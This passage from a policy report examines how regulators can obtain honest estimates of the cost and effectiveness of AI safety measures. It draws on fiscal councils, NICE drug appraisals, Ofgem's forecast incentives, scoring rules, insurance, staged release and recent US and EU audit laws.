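Newer evidence on national bodies is more encouraging. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Many of them set up an independent fiscal institution during that time, usually a small council that checks or endorses the government's forecasts. Because they did so in different years, the study could compare countries that already had one with countries that didn't yet. After a country set one up, the government's own forecasts of economic growth became more accurate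 within two years, and its forecasts of revenue and spending did so after four to five years.

The study measured the ministries' errors, so it doesn't show that the councils would forecast better than the ministries. It suggests that a ministry takes more care when someone will publicly compare its figures with the outcome. The delay fits this explanation, because a council needs several years of results to show publicly that a ministry forecasts poorly. A council has less to improve where the official forecasts are already good. Austria's fiscal council, for example, found no systematic bias in the finance ministry's forecasts for 2005 to 2023.

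This would favour having a permanent body check AI developers' estimates over many years. But someone who estimates how much a classifier reduces the risk of a catastrophe may never learn whether they were right, whereas a budget forecaster learns the true deficit soon after the year ends.

### Taking apart the company's model

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the health service should pay for. It has manufacturers' estimates checked independently, although nobody can fully verify them. The manufacturer submits its evidence and an economic model that estimates the drug's cost per QALY (an extra year of healthy life, as explained in the previous section). An outside academic group then examines the model, changes the assumptions it finds unconvincing and calculates its own figure. A committee considers both analyses and makes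 a recommendation.

*A Review of Issues Affecting the Efficiency of Decision Making* (Walton, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) compared the figures in 146 of these appraisals, most of which concerned cancer, heart disease and other serious conditions. The companies' estimates averaged £31,635 per QALY, and the academic groups' averaged £51,644. In the median case, the academic figure was 32.7% higher than the company's. The median difference was 41.1% for advanced cancers and 22.5% for other cancers.

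A difference of that size can change the decision. NICE's normal limit at the time was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. If a company estimated £25,000 and the academic group raised that by 32.7%, the result would be about £33,200, above that limit. The mean gap was 63%, about twice the median, because the academic groups raised some estimates to several times the companies' figures.

The real gap may be even larger, because the averages leave out cases where a company claimed that its drug was both better and cheaper than the alternative and the academic group disagreed. The researchers also had to drop 27 appraisals because important figures were missing or blacked out in the published documents. Outsiders therefore can't check those appraisals, even though NICE's reviewers could see the numbers.

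The gap between the companies' estimates and the academic groups' doesn't show which were more accurate. Walton and colleagues could compare the two only with each other, because nobody later measures the true cost per QALY over patients' whole lives. The companies had an obvious reason to submit low figures, and theirs were lower, as one would expect, but the academic groups may be too cautious.

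The committee doesn't automatically side with the academics. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that the figure the committee used for its decision was closer to the academic group's than to the company's in 55% of cases in 2023–24 and 70% in 2024–25. ABPI represents drug companies and would probably like those percentages to be lower, but by its own count the committee's figure was closer to the company's in nearly a third of the 2024–25 cases.

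The process also affects prices. In the appraisals that Walton and colleagues studied, the committee's first recommendation was negative for 84 of the 146 drugs, but it later approved 61 of those 84. The main reason was a new or larger discount from the company in 38% of these reversals, and a restriction to patients for whom the drug was better value in another third. New evidence or analysis was the main reason in only about 12%. So the review was useful even when it didn't settle whose estimate was right, because it gave the company a reason to offer better terms.

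This kind of review takes time. The companies waited an average of 98 days for final guidance after a positive first recommendation and 240 days after a negative one. NICE also lets the company build the model, which saves the academics months of work but means they start from the company's structure. They can question how long a benefit lasts, for example, but may be less likely to notice if the model leaves out something important.

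An AI developer's estimate of r could go through the same process. In the third section's invented example, r was 75% or 25% depending on how many attackers kept trying. An outside group could show the regulator that the developer had chosen the favourable assumption and that the decision depended on it, even if the group couldn't show which assumption was true.

### Officials who check other officials

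Governments have their own reviewers, with differing powers, who check whether the analysis in a department's impact assessment is good enough. These reviewers normally don't produce a competing estimate.

| Reviewer | Who sits on it | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) | Staff in the president's budget office | A significant draft rule, which it can return to the agency |
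| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | Outside experts whom the government appoints | Nothing, although it can publish a finding that an assessment is not fit for purpose |
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Commission officials and outside experts | A draft proposal, unless the Commission's political leaders let it go ahead |

OIRA is the most powerful of the three and the least independent. It is part of the White House, and a president who wants a rule badly enough can get it through regardless of the analysis. OIRA rarely rejects rules. It formally returns fewer than 1% of drafts, and agencies withdraw about 6% during its review. Mostly it negotiates changes with the agency, often after the agency has decided what the rule should do.

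OIRA's approval does not guarantee a good estimate. OIRA reviewed the 2011 mercury rule, for which the EPA forecast costs several times higher than later estimates. During the first Trump administration, it also approved an analysis that supported weaker limits on car emissions and contained a calculation implying that cheaper cars would reduce demand for cars.

A reviewer can ask for better evidence, but sometimes none exists. The European board rejected the first draft of the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021, but the Commission was still guessing how many AI systems would count as high-risk.

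Since 2025, the pressure on all three reviewers has come mainly from governments that want fewer rules. In the United States, OIRA now also covers independent agencies and has to apply the ten-for-one repeal order. Britain promised in March 2025 to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, and the European Commission has a similar target. Departments with such targets benefit from high estimates of what old rules cost, so reviewers who are used to catching underestimates now also need to catch overestimates.

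The Commission has sometimes avoided the usual scrutiny by declaring a proposal urgent. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several such proposals, because it hadn't properly justified departing from its own rules on evidence and consultation.

There is one detailed check on whether internal review catches mistakes. When a US agency wants the public or companies to fill in forms, it has to estimate how many hours this will take, and both the agency and OIRA review the estimate. In 2018 GAO examined 200 of these estimates. According to Rinehart, GAO found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The reviewers had missed both errors. For comparison, the Commerce Department expected its whole AI reporting rule to take 5,000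 hours a year.

GAO also found that 76 of the 200 estimates gave no cost in dollars. Agencies often had no standard method and relied on the judgement of the staff who ran the programme. Hardly anyone checked the figures once people had started filling in the forms. Two large errors among 200 estimates don't show how common such errors are, but they went in opposite directions, which suggests carelessness more than bias. Checking the estimates with a few people who had completed the forms might have caught both errors.

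### How independence fails

An independent estimator usually has to get its data from the party it is checking, so it can pass on that party's bias even if it has no stake in the outcome. The Commission's forecasters relied on finance ministries, California's economists asked companies how long a risk assessment would take, and METR used OpenAI's test scores to interpret its own results.

CAPE partly avoids this problem by collecting records of past costs as well as forecasts. Contractors must send it data from their accounting systems, and its database covers about 850 weapon programmes. If a company promises an unusually cheap missile, CAPE can look up what similar missiles cost. The figures still come from industry, but a contractor would struggle to distort years of accounts to suit a weapon that nobody had yet proposed. No regulator has a comparable archive of what AI safety measures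 cost.

A shortage of experts can also make an independent body less accurate. Congress expanded CAPE's duties in 2009, and the Defense Department planned to give it 210 civilian staff. CAPE never reached that number, and by 2020 it had 120. Each analyst reviewed an average of about $19 billion of planned spending in 2011 and more than $30 billion ten years later. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that cuts to the cost database put the quality of estimates at risk. Similarly, NICE expected its appraisals to rise from 30 in 2015 to 75 a year but had no plans to add committees.

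An overworked reviewer may accept more of what the company submits, even if nobody pressures it to, and its published reports may look the same as before. This is a particular danger in AI because developers want to hire the same people who can test a leading model's safeguards.

A government tester who hopes to work for a developer in two years could be reluctant to write a report that would hurt their chances, even if they earn nothing from the developer now. This effect is difficult to measure because the tester doesn't have to falsify anything, only choose the less alarming of two reasonable assumptions. A tester who used to work for a developer may know where to look for hidden costs, but may also share its assumptions about what counts as a serious failure.

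Politicians can threaten to abolish an independent body. In 2023 the House of Representatives backed a provision to abolish CAPE. The Biden administration "strongly" opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*. The administration defended CAPE by crediting it with the fall in median cost growth from 27% to 3%, the same comparison the department used in its own account. An office that must justify its existence every few years has a reason to present its record favourably, and perhaps to avoid offending the committees that fund it.

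A body with secure funding can still have a sponsor with an agenda. The Defense Department paid for the 2005 study of its own estimators, although the researchers were frank about how weak their evidence was. In AI, a foundation that wants stricter rules might pay a research group to estimate how well classifiers work. The group would have no contract with any developer, but its sponsor would gain from a high r. The sponsor might get one just by choosing which measures the group studies, as drug companies may do with their products.

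## How can a regulator get honest figures from a developer?

Independent estimators often depend on the developer's data, so a regulator that sets up an independent body still needs accurate figures from the developer. The regulator learns little by asking for them if the developer gains by exaggerating and nobody can check the answer.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much someone can learn from an informed party whose interests differ from their own. Suppose a classifier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million, and the developer wants the regulator to act as if it were $10 million higher than it is. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add $10 million. If the regulator then subtracted $10 million, the developer would add $20 million. In their model, the developer can credibly convey only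 whether the cost is below or above $30 million, and the regulator then assumes the middle of that range, $15 million or $65 million. A developer with a cost of $25 million would like the regulator to assume $35 million. That is closer to $15 million than to $65 million, so the developer truthfully reports that its cost is below $30 million.

If the developer wanted to exaggerate by $25 million or more, nothing it said would be credible. Even an honest developer with a true cost of $35 million would face a regulator who assumes $65 million, and it couldn't prove that its cost is lower.

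### When silence is informative

A regulator can learn a lot from a developer's refusal to answer if the developer can prove its figure, for example by opening its computing records to an inspector. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed this separately.

Suppose five developers have classifiers that stop 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% of attacks in the same test, and each wants to look good. If all stay silent, the regulator assumes each classifier stops the average, 75%. The two best developers will therefore publish their results. The other three average 65%, so the developer with 75% now gains by publishing too. The last two average 60%, so the developer with 65% publishes as well. The regulator can then conclude that the silent developer has the worst result.

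This works only if the regulator knows that the developer has the figure and could reveal it with little effort or harm. The developer may never have run the test, or may have a good reason to keep the result secret, such as not wanting to help attackers. Bad results are also easy to hide if nobody knows how many tests took place, as with the unpublished drug trials. A regulator could require developers to register each test before running it, so that it can tell when a result is missing.

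The regulator could also announce that it will replace any missing figure with the plausible value the developer would like least. That would be a low cost estimate if the developer opposes a mandate, or a low effectiveness estimate if it wants approval for its own safeguard.

### Adopt the measure or pay

A regulator can sometimes learn about a developer's costs without asking for a figure. Suppose it lets each developer either adopt a classifier or pay a charge of $40 million a year. A developer that would spend $20 million a year on the classifier will adopt it, and one that would spend $60 million will pay the charge. Each choice shows whether the developer's cost is above or below $40 million.

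If the classifier prevents $40 million of expected harm at each company, developers' choices are also efficient, because they adopt it only where it prevents more harm than it costs them. But to set the charge at that level, the regulator has to know r, p and L, which are harder to estimate than C. It also has to check that developers who claim to have adopted the classifier haven't installed one too weak to be useful.

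The choice reveals only the developer's own cost. If the classifier costs the developer $20 million but the refused requests cost its users another $50 million, the developer may still adopt it rather than pay the $40 million charge, although the total cost is $70 million. Developers may also pay the charge to mislead the regulator. A developer that could run the classifier for $35 million a year loses $5 million a year by paying the charge instead, but it may save far more later if this convinces the regulator that the classifier is too expensive to make compulsory.

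*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) studies a regulator that can see what a firm spends but not how little it could have spent. Its solution is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. For example, a government that pays firms to run a safeguard could offer either a fixed $50 million or a refund of actual costs plus $2 million. A firm that can do the work for $40 million would choose the fixed payment, because it would earn $10 million instead of $2 million. A firm that needs $60 million would choose the refund, because it would lose $10 million on the fixed payment.

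The government now knows which firm is which, but it has paid the efficient one $10 million more than its costs. Some overpayment is unavoidable. If the government cut the fixed payment to $41 million, the efficient firm would prefer the refund and no longer have a reason to keep its costs down.

### Ofgem's incentive for honest forecasts

Ofgem, which regulates Britain's energy networks, used a menu of this kind for more than 15 years, starting in 2005. Power lines and gas pipes are local monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each network company may spend and recover from customers over several years. The companies know more about their costs than Ofgem does, and they gain from a high allowance.

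Ofgem designed its scheme, the Information Quality Incentive, to make an honest forecast the most profitable one. *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, explains how it worked for companies that distribute electricity. Ofgem set each company's allowance by giving its own estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%. A company that spent less than its allowance kept a share of the saving, and one that spent more bore the same share of the excess. A lower forecast brought a larger share and a better upfront payment:

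gain = share × (allowance − actual spending) + upfront payment

The table shows the results for a company that expects to spend £100 million, when Ofgem's own estimate is also £100 million.

| Company's forecast | Share | Gain before upfront payment | Upfront payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90 million | 65% | −£1.6 million | £3.1 million | £1.5 million |
| £100 million | 60% | £0 | £1.7 million | £1.7 million |
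| £110 million | 55% | £1.4 million | £0.1 million | £1.5 million |
| £120 million | 50% | £2.5 million | −£1.8 million | £0.7 million |
| £130 million | 45% | £3.4 million | −£3.9 million | −£0.6 million |

Without the upfront payment, the company would earn the most by forecasting £130 million. The payment makes the honest forecast of £100 million the most profitable, but only by a small margin. In millions of pounds, the loss from a false forecast is about the square of the error divided by 400, so adding £10 million costs the company only £0.25 million. The terms for gas distribution gave companies even less incentive to forecast honestly. In an example from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have received £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than the best possible reward.

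The companies' forecasts were systematically higher than their spending. In Ofgem's 2018 comparison, which partly relied on expected spending, the gap ranged from about 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and the group of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could come from real efficiency, since the scheme also rewarded companies for saving money after making their forecasts. It isn't possible to tell from the comparison how much was exaggeration.

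Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) explains why the regulator dropped the scheme for gas networks and electricity transmission. Ofgem thought the scheme was complex and often misunderstood, but its main objection was that the scheme needed an official estimate independent of the company's forecast, which Ofgem couldn't count on having in these sectors. Suppose the company in the table forecasts £110 million and Ofgem raises its own estimate from £100 million to £105 million in response. On the table's terms, the company would then gain about £4.6 million instead of £1.7 million, so it would profit from exaggerating.

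Some companies wanted to keep the scheme. SP Energy Networks accepted that it had flaws but thought it was better than the alternative, according to the trade magazine Utility Week.

Under the replacement, each company kept a single share of all its savings, which depended on how well Ofgem could estimate the company's costs independently. Ofgem calculated the share as a weighted average of 50% for costs it could estimate confidently and 15% for the rest, so a company with half its spending in each group would keep 32.5%. This reduced the profit from exaggerating for the companies whose costs Ofgem knew least about. It also weakened their incentive to save money, and two companies objected that strong incentives were most needed where costs were uncertain.

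Ofgem also began to reward or penalise the business plans themselves. Leaving out required information cost a company 0.5% of its allowed spending, and Ofgem charged 10% of any poorly justified costs that it removed. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) lists the results for eight companies. Five gained between £0.6 million and £21.8 million, two received nothing, and National Grid's electricity transmission company lost £64.1 million. These payments do not show that the forecasts became more honest. Some companies asked Ofgem to bring back the old scheme for the next round, but it refused and decided to rely more on comparing companies with one another where their costs were similar enough.

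An AI regulator would find much of this hard to copy. Ofgem can reward a company for a good forecast because it controls how much the company may charge its customers. An AI regulator would have to use fees, fines or subsidies instead. It would also have no independent estimate of what most safety measures should cost, and only a handful of leading developers to compare.

A simpler version might work for computing costs, which someone can meter afterwards. But the regulator shouldn't just penalise the gap between forecast and outcome, because a developer that forecast too much could avoid the penalty by wasting computing. Under Ofgem's scheme, companies always gained by spending less, whatever they had forecast.

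### Paying for accurate probabilities

A regulator can use the same principle to ask how likely a safeguard is to fail. Brier (1950), a meteorologist, proposed scoring probability forecasts by their squared error. If a developer gives the probability of a failure as q, its score is (1 − q)² if the failure happens and q² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the average score is:

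p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The developer can't change p(1 − p) by what it says, so it does best by setting q equal to p.

Suppose a developer privately thinks there is a 20% chance that outside testers will find a serious failure within six months, and it has to pay $10 million times its score. If it says 20%, it expects to pay $1.6 million. If it says 5%, it expects to pay $1.825 million. Honesty therefore saves it $225,000 on average, which is enough only if it wouldn't gain more elsewhere by giving the lower figure. If saying 5% wins approval for a product that will earn $50 million, the developer will accept the worse score.

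The incentive to report honestly almost disappears for rare events. A developer that believes the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% but reports 0.1% expects to lose only 0.009² × $10 million, or $810 a year. To raise this to $1 million, the regulator would have to multiply the score by about $12 billion instead of $10 million. With the $10 million multiplier, a developer that believes the chance is one in 10,000 but reports one in a million expects to lose about ten cents.

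Other scoring formulas impose a larger penalty for a very low forecast if the event then happens. But the developer would owe the penalty just after a catastrophe, when it might be bankrupt. Such forecasts are also difficult for anyone else to judge, since even a decade without a catastrophe provides little evidence about their accuracy.

Scoring a developer's forecasts is more useful for events that happen often, such as serious failures in outside tests, refusals of harmless requests, or rule-breaking answers. A regulator could build a record of each developer's accuracy within months. Someone other than the developer would have to count the events, because the developer could improve its score by overlooking some. A bad record would be a good reason to doubt the developer's forecasts, though a good one wouldn't prove that it can forecast catastrophes.

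### Testing on a few users first

In their preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles avoid the need to ask developers about risk. In their model, a developer can sell an AI system to everyone immediately or try it on a limited number of users first. The system may harm people outside the transaction, and the harm grows with the number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic about this harm as society is, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

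Suppose each user is willing to pay $10. The regulator thinks the harm per user is equally likely to be $5 or $25, so it expects $15, while the developer is sure the harm is only $3. The regulator could tax the developer for whatever harm it turns out to cause. This would lead the developer to make the right decision if both sides held the same beliefs. But this developer expects to pay $3 in tax and make a $7 profit on each user, so it sells to everyone, even though the regulator expects a loss of $5 per user.

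The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance. In the model, a regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could set this tax exactly right. But if it has to ask the developer what it believes, the developer has a reason to sound more worried than it is, because pessimists pay a lower tax under the formula. If the tax rate were the same for everyone, developers with different beliefs would test on different numbers of people, and most of those numbers would be wrong.

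The better policy in the model is to test the system by limiting the number of users at first, then approve or withdraw it depending on the harm found. If 10,000 users are enough to find out the harm in this example, the test has an expected cost of $50,000. There is a 50% chance that the harm is $5, in which case selling to a million people brings a net benefit of $5 million, so the test is well worth running. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to sell to at least as many people as the regulator allows and so sells up to the limit.

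These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one developer, that the test results are public, and that a withdrawn system does no further harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if withdrawal is impossible, the regulator should simply allow or forbid the release based on its own estimate, so it still needs a good one. They also assume that harm is proportional to the number of users. This might be roughly right for fraud, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack, and a test on 10,000 ordinary customers would probably reveal nothing about that risk.

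The developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model are sincere but mistaken, so the main problem it addresses is how both sides can learn about an uncertain risk, rather than how a regulator can extract hidden information. Staged release is therefore better suited to a developer that is honestly too optimistic than to one that conceals test results it already has. Guerreiro and colleagues think a tax on actual harm works well when the developer knows much more than the regulator, the two disagree only slightly and the tax is enforceable.

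Developers already carry out limited releases of their own. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Such a release helps a regulator only if the regulator can also see the results.

### Fines and liability

The most direct way to get honest figures is to punish false statements. A fine deters a lie if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is larger than the gain from lying. If understating a failure rate is worth $50 million and a lie has a 10% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Backchecks can increase the chance of detection, so that a smaller fine is enough.

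Fines work best for facts, such as how much computing a classifier used or how many tests the developer ran. It's much harder to prove that an estimate of r was a lie, because the developer can say it expected most attackers to give up. Large fines may also encourage developers to be vague, so the regulator has to specify which figures it wants.

Liability could make some of the figures unnecessary. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would decide for itself whether to use a classifier by comparing the cost with the loss prevented. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) make this argument. Liability grows automatically with the risk, and it leaves the choice of measures to the companies, which often know best which ones are cost-effective.

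In practice, developers rarely bear the whole loss. In the first section's example, a classifier costs $100 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected loss by removing 40% of a 1% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. A developer with only $10 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so it would save just $40 million a year and have no financial reason to adopt the classifier. Victims may also be unable to show which model caused the harm. And according to an article in Noema, current US law generally makes AI developers liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. That gives them little reason to invest in precautions that aren't established yet.

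### Can an insurer's price serve as an estimate?

Some proposals would require developers to buy insurance, which would provide money to pay for harm and make someone other than the developer estimate the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors insurance over state-licensed assessors that developers choose and pay. Such an assessor may win more customers by underestimating the risk, whereas an insurer would lose its own capital.

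An insurer also gains if the risk falls after it has sold the policy. A LawAI blog post gives examples from car insurance, where insurers pay for safety training, monitor how customers drive and have invested in research on headlights.

Insurance premiums could also be used to estimate r. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and would charge $12 million if the developer installed a classifier. The insurer apparently thinks the classifier removes about 40% of the insured risk. The true figure is higher if part of the premium pays for overheads that the classifier doesn't affect. The regulator wouldn't need to see the developer's test results, as long as the insurer had seen them.

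CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often don't know which models their customers run, what those models are used for or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The article warns that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers in that market still can't verify their customers' security well enough to make them improve it. Some large insurers have responded to AI by trying to exclude it from their corporate policies.

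Insurers have no past losses from AI catastrophes to learn from. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would make a market for insurance against them possible, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging the risks. If that is right, a regulator can't rely on insurance instead of independent estimates, because insurers need those estimates before they can set a price.

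Putting an insurer's own money at risk is also less of a safeguard when losses are very rare. An insurer that charges half of what it should for a one-in-200-year risk will probably profit for decades, and the managers who set the price may retire before anyone discovers the mistake. Policy limits weaken the safeguard too, because an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion has no reason to work out whether a catastrophe would cost $5 billion or $50 billion.

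Other investors could take on some of the larger losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but can lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. The return investors demand would be another estimate of the risk, but they would have no more past losses to learn from than insurers do.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters itself and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk, which independent experts would help set. This would provide more money than a private insurer could, though Trout points out that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. But the experts wouldn't lose their own money if they were wrong, so the main argument for trusting an insurer's estimate wouldn't apply to theirs.

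### Estimates from both sides

A regulator can also ask for estimates from parties that want opposite answers. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that this can bring out the truth even if the decision-maker is unsophisticated, provided that each side has the relevant facts and can prove them. Any fact that one side would prefer to hide is likely to help the other. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) added that two people with opposite goals may look harder for evidence than one neutral investigator who has to find evidence for both sides.

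The dispute between CEPS and Mueller over the AI Act's cost worked partly this way. Each side exposed a weak assumption in the other's figure, though neither was neutral.

Ofgem's scheme led to a similar argument. In 2014, after electricity distributors had submitted their plans, Ofgem lowered its own estimate of their costs, which would have left none of them with an upfront reward. It then softened the terms, at a cost to customers of about £290 million. British Gas, an energy supplier, appealed, arguing that the money couldn't improve forecasts the companies had already made, and that companies would expect similar generosity next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trusting the scheme if it changed its cost estimate and left the terms alone. It also pointed out that the two changes together reduced the companies' revenue by £372 million. British Gas answered that customers would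 have received those savings anyway, so they didn't justify softening the terms.

British Gas also submitted a consultant's calculation that the softer terms gave the companies 17 times as much as they needed to offset the effect of the new estimate. The Competition and Markets Authority wasn't persuaded, because the calculation assumed that Ofgem's newer data was the only reason it and the companies disagreed. In *British Gas Trading Limited*, the Authority concluded that Ofgem hadn't been wrong to adjust the terms. Each side was able to find a weak point in the other's figures because both had the forecasts and the payment formula.

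A campaign group that disputes a developer's estimate can question the assumptions, but it usually can't check the usage logs or the computing bill. A regulator could let the group's experts examine these records in confidence and could pay for their work, since the developer can probably afford far more analysts.

A regulator that asks a second developer may not get an opposing view, because both developers may want it to believe the same thing. According to an earlier version of the staged-release paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), Callander and Li (2024) found that when firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, competition between them makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information.

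Two opponents can also leave the same harm out of their estimates. If a developer and a campaign group argued about a classifier, the developer would count its computing costs and lost sales, and the group would count the attacks prevented. Neither would have much reason to find out how the classifier affected a chemist whose harmless questions went unanswered.

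## Who should produce the estimates, and who does so now?

By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws that either bring in outsiders to assess leading AI developers or make developers disclose how much they use outside assessors. None of these laws requires anyone to estimate what a safety measure costs or what share of the risk it removes. The assessors mostly check whether a developer has followed the rules and its own promises, so a regulator who needs C and r still has to find someone to produce them.

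### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York have similar laws but don't require an audit.

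The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the audit rules don't limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer. An audit firm with a single large client would seem to qualify as independent, even though that client could ruin it by switching to another auditor.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. This is narrower than an audit of "model risks and mitigations", which is how a law firm's article on Mondaq describes it. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that an outside team will test its classifier before each release and that managers will review the results. If the team finds that the classifier stops only 30% of attacks, and the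 managers review this finding and release the model anyway, the developer has kept both promises and the auditor could report that it complied.

Under the Act, a framework must describe the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The Act doesn't prescribe a method or require a numerical estimate, and the framework doesn't have to cover cost. The auditor can see any material "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but a developer could reasonably refuse to show its computing bills to an auditor who is only checking compliance.

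State officials can see even less than the auditor. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report. If they ask to see the report, the developer may still redact whatever it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost $10 million, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the penalty, though bad publicity might cost more. OpenAI, which would have to comply, endorsed the bill.

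### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the same kind of framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that large developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, stating how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, one of the RAISE Act's original aims was a third-party review of each developer's safety plan, but legislators later aligned the text with California's.

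New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might have the power to ask developers for standard figures on refusals or computing, but this isn't clear.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims, including claims about effectiveness. But the report says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Officials can't verify a claim about a classifier if nobody outside the company can test the classifier.

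California passed two laws in September 2026 that could help to supply the testers. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay these organisations at market rates but don't have to use them. A court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case. An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers who met such an organisation's standards from lawsuits over harm. Connecticut had already created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations that spring, although the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework".

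The other law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an early version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. The law is stricter about employees who become auditors, because nobody can audit work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must also state which evidence they couldn't obtain, which would be very useful to a regulator, but they give the report to the company.

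An AI policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects these laws to be a first step towards compulsory audits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations to audit them and report to federal officials.

The European Commission has more power to investigate for itself. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 68*, it selects a panel of experts who must be independent of every AI provider, and it may appoint evaluators from that panel. More detailed rules for choosing evaluators were still in preparation when Digital Watch published *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the Commission has since set them out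 in an implementing regulation.

This is the only one of these laws under which officials choose the assessor, but they can't use the power routinely to collect estimates. According to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, an unofficial copy of the text, they can use it only to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't sufficient or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. An investigation of those risks could produce evidence about r, but neither purpose covers what a measure costs.

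### Institutes and voluntary promises

The government institutes in Britain and the United States, UK AISI and CAISI, have done more hands-on testing of safeguards than any of these laws has yet produced. They choose their methods and don't depend on fees from developers. But they test by agreement with developers, who can limit what they see, and the public has seen some of their findings only in the developers' own documents.

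In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Nobody can enforce it in court. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute describes another voluntary document, released by the White House and some leading developers, as a path towards self-regulation. Londoño considers it largely a positive step but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

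Anthropic also promised that month to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Such evaluators could learn much more than someone who visits once a year. For example, they could track a classifier's refusal rate from week to week and notice which tests the company didn't publish. How much a regulator would gain depends on who picks the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without the developer's permission.

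| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary to check compliance | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Developer, if it uses one | Developer, normally | Whatever the developer allows | Summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement |
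| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, from those the state has designated or registered | Developer | Whatever the developer allows | Information about the auditor, but not necessarily its findings |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Presumably the Commission | The model and, on request, its source code | Largely up to the Commission |
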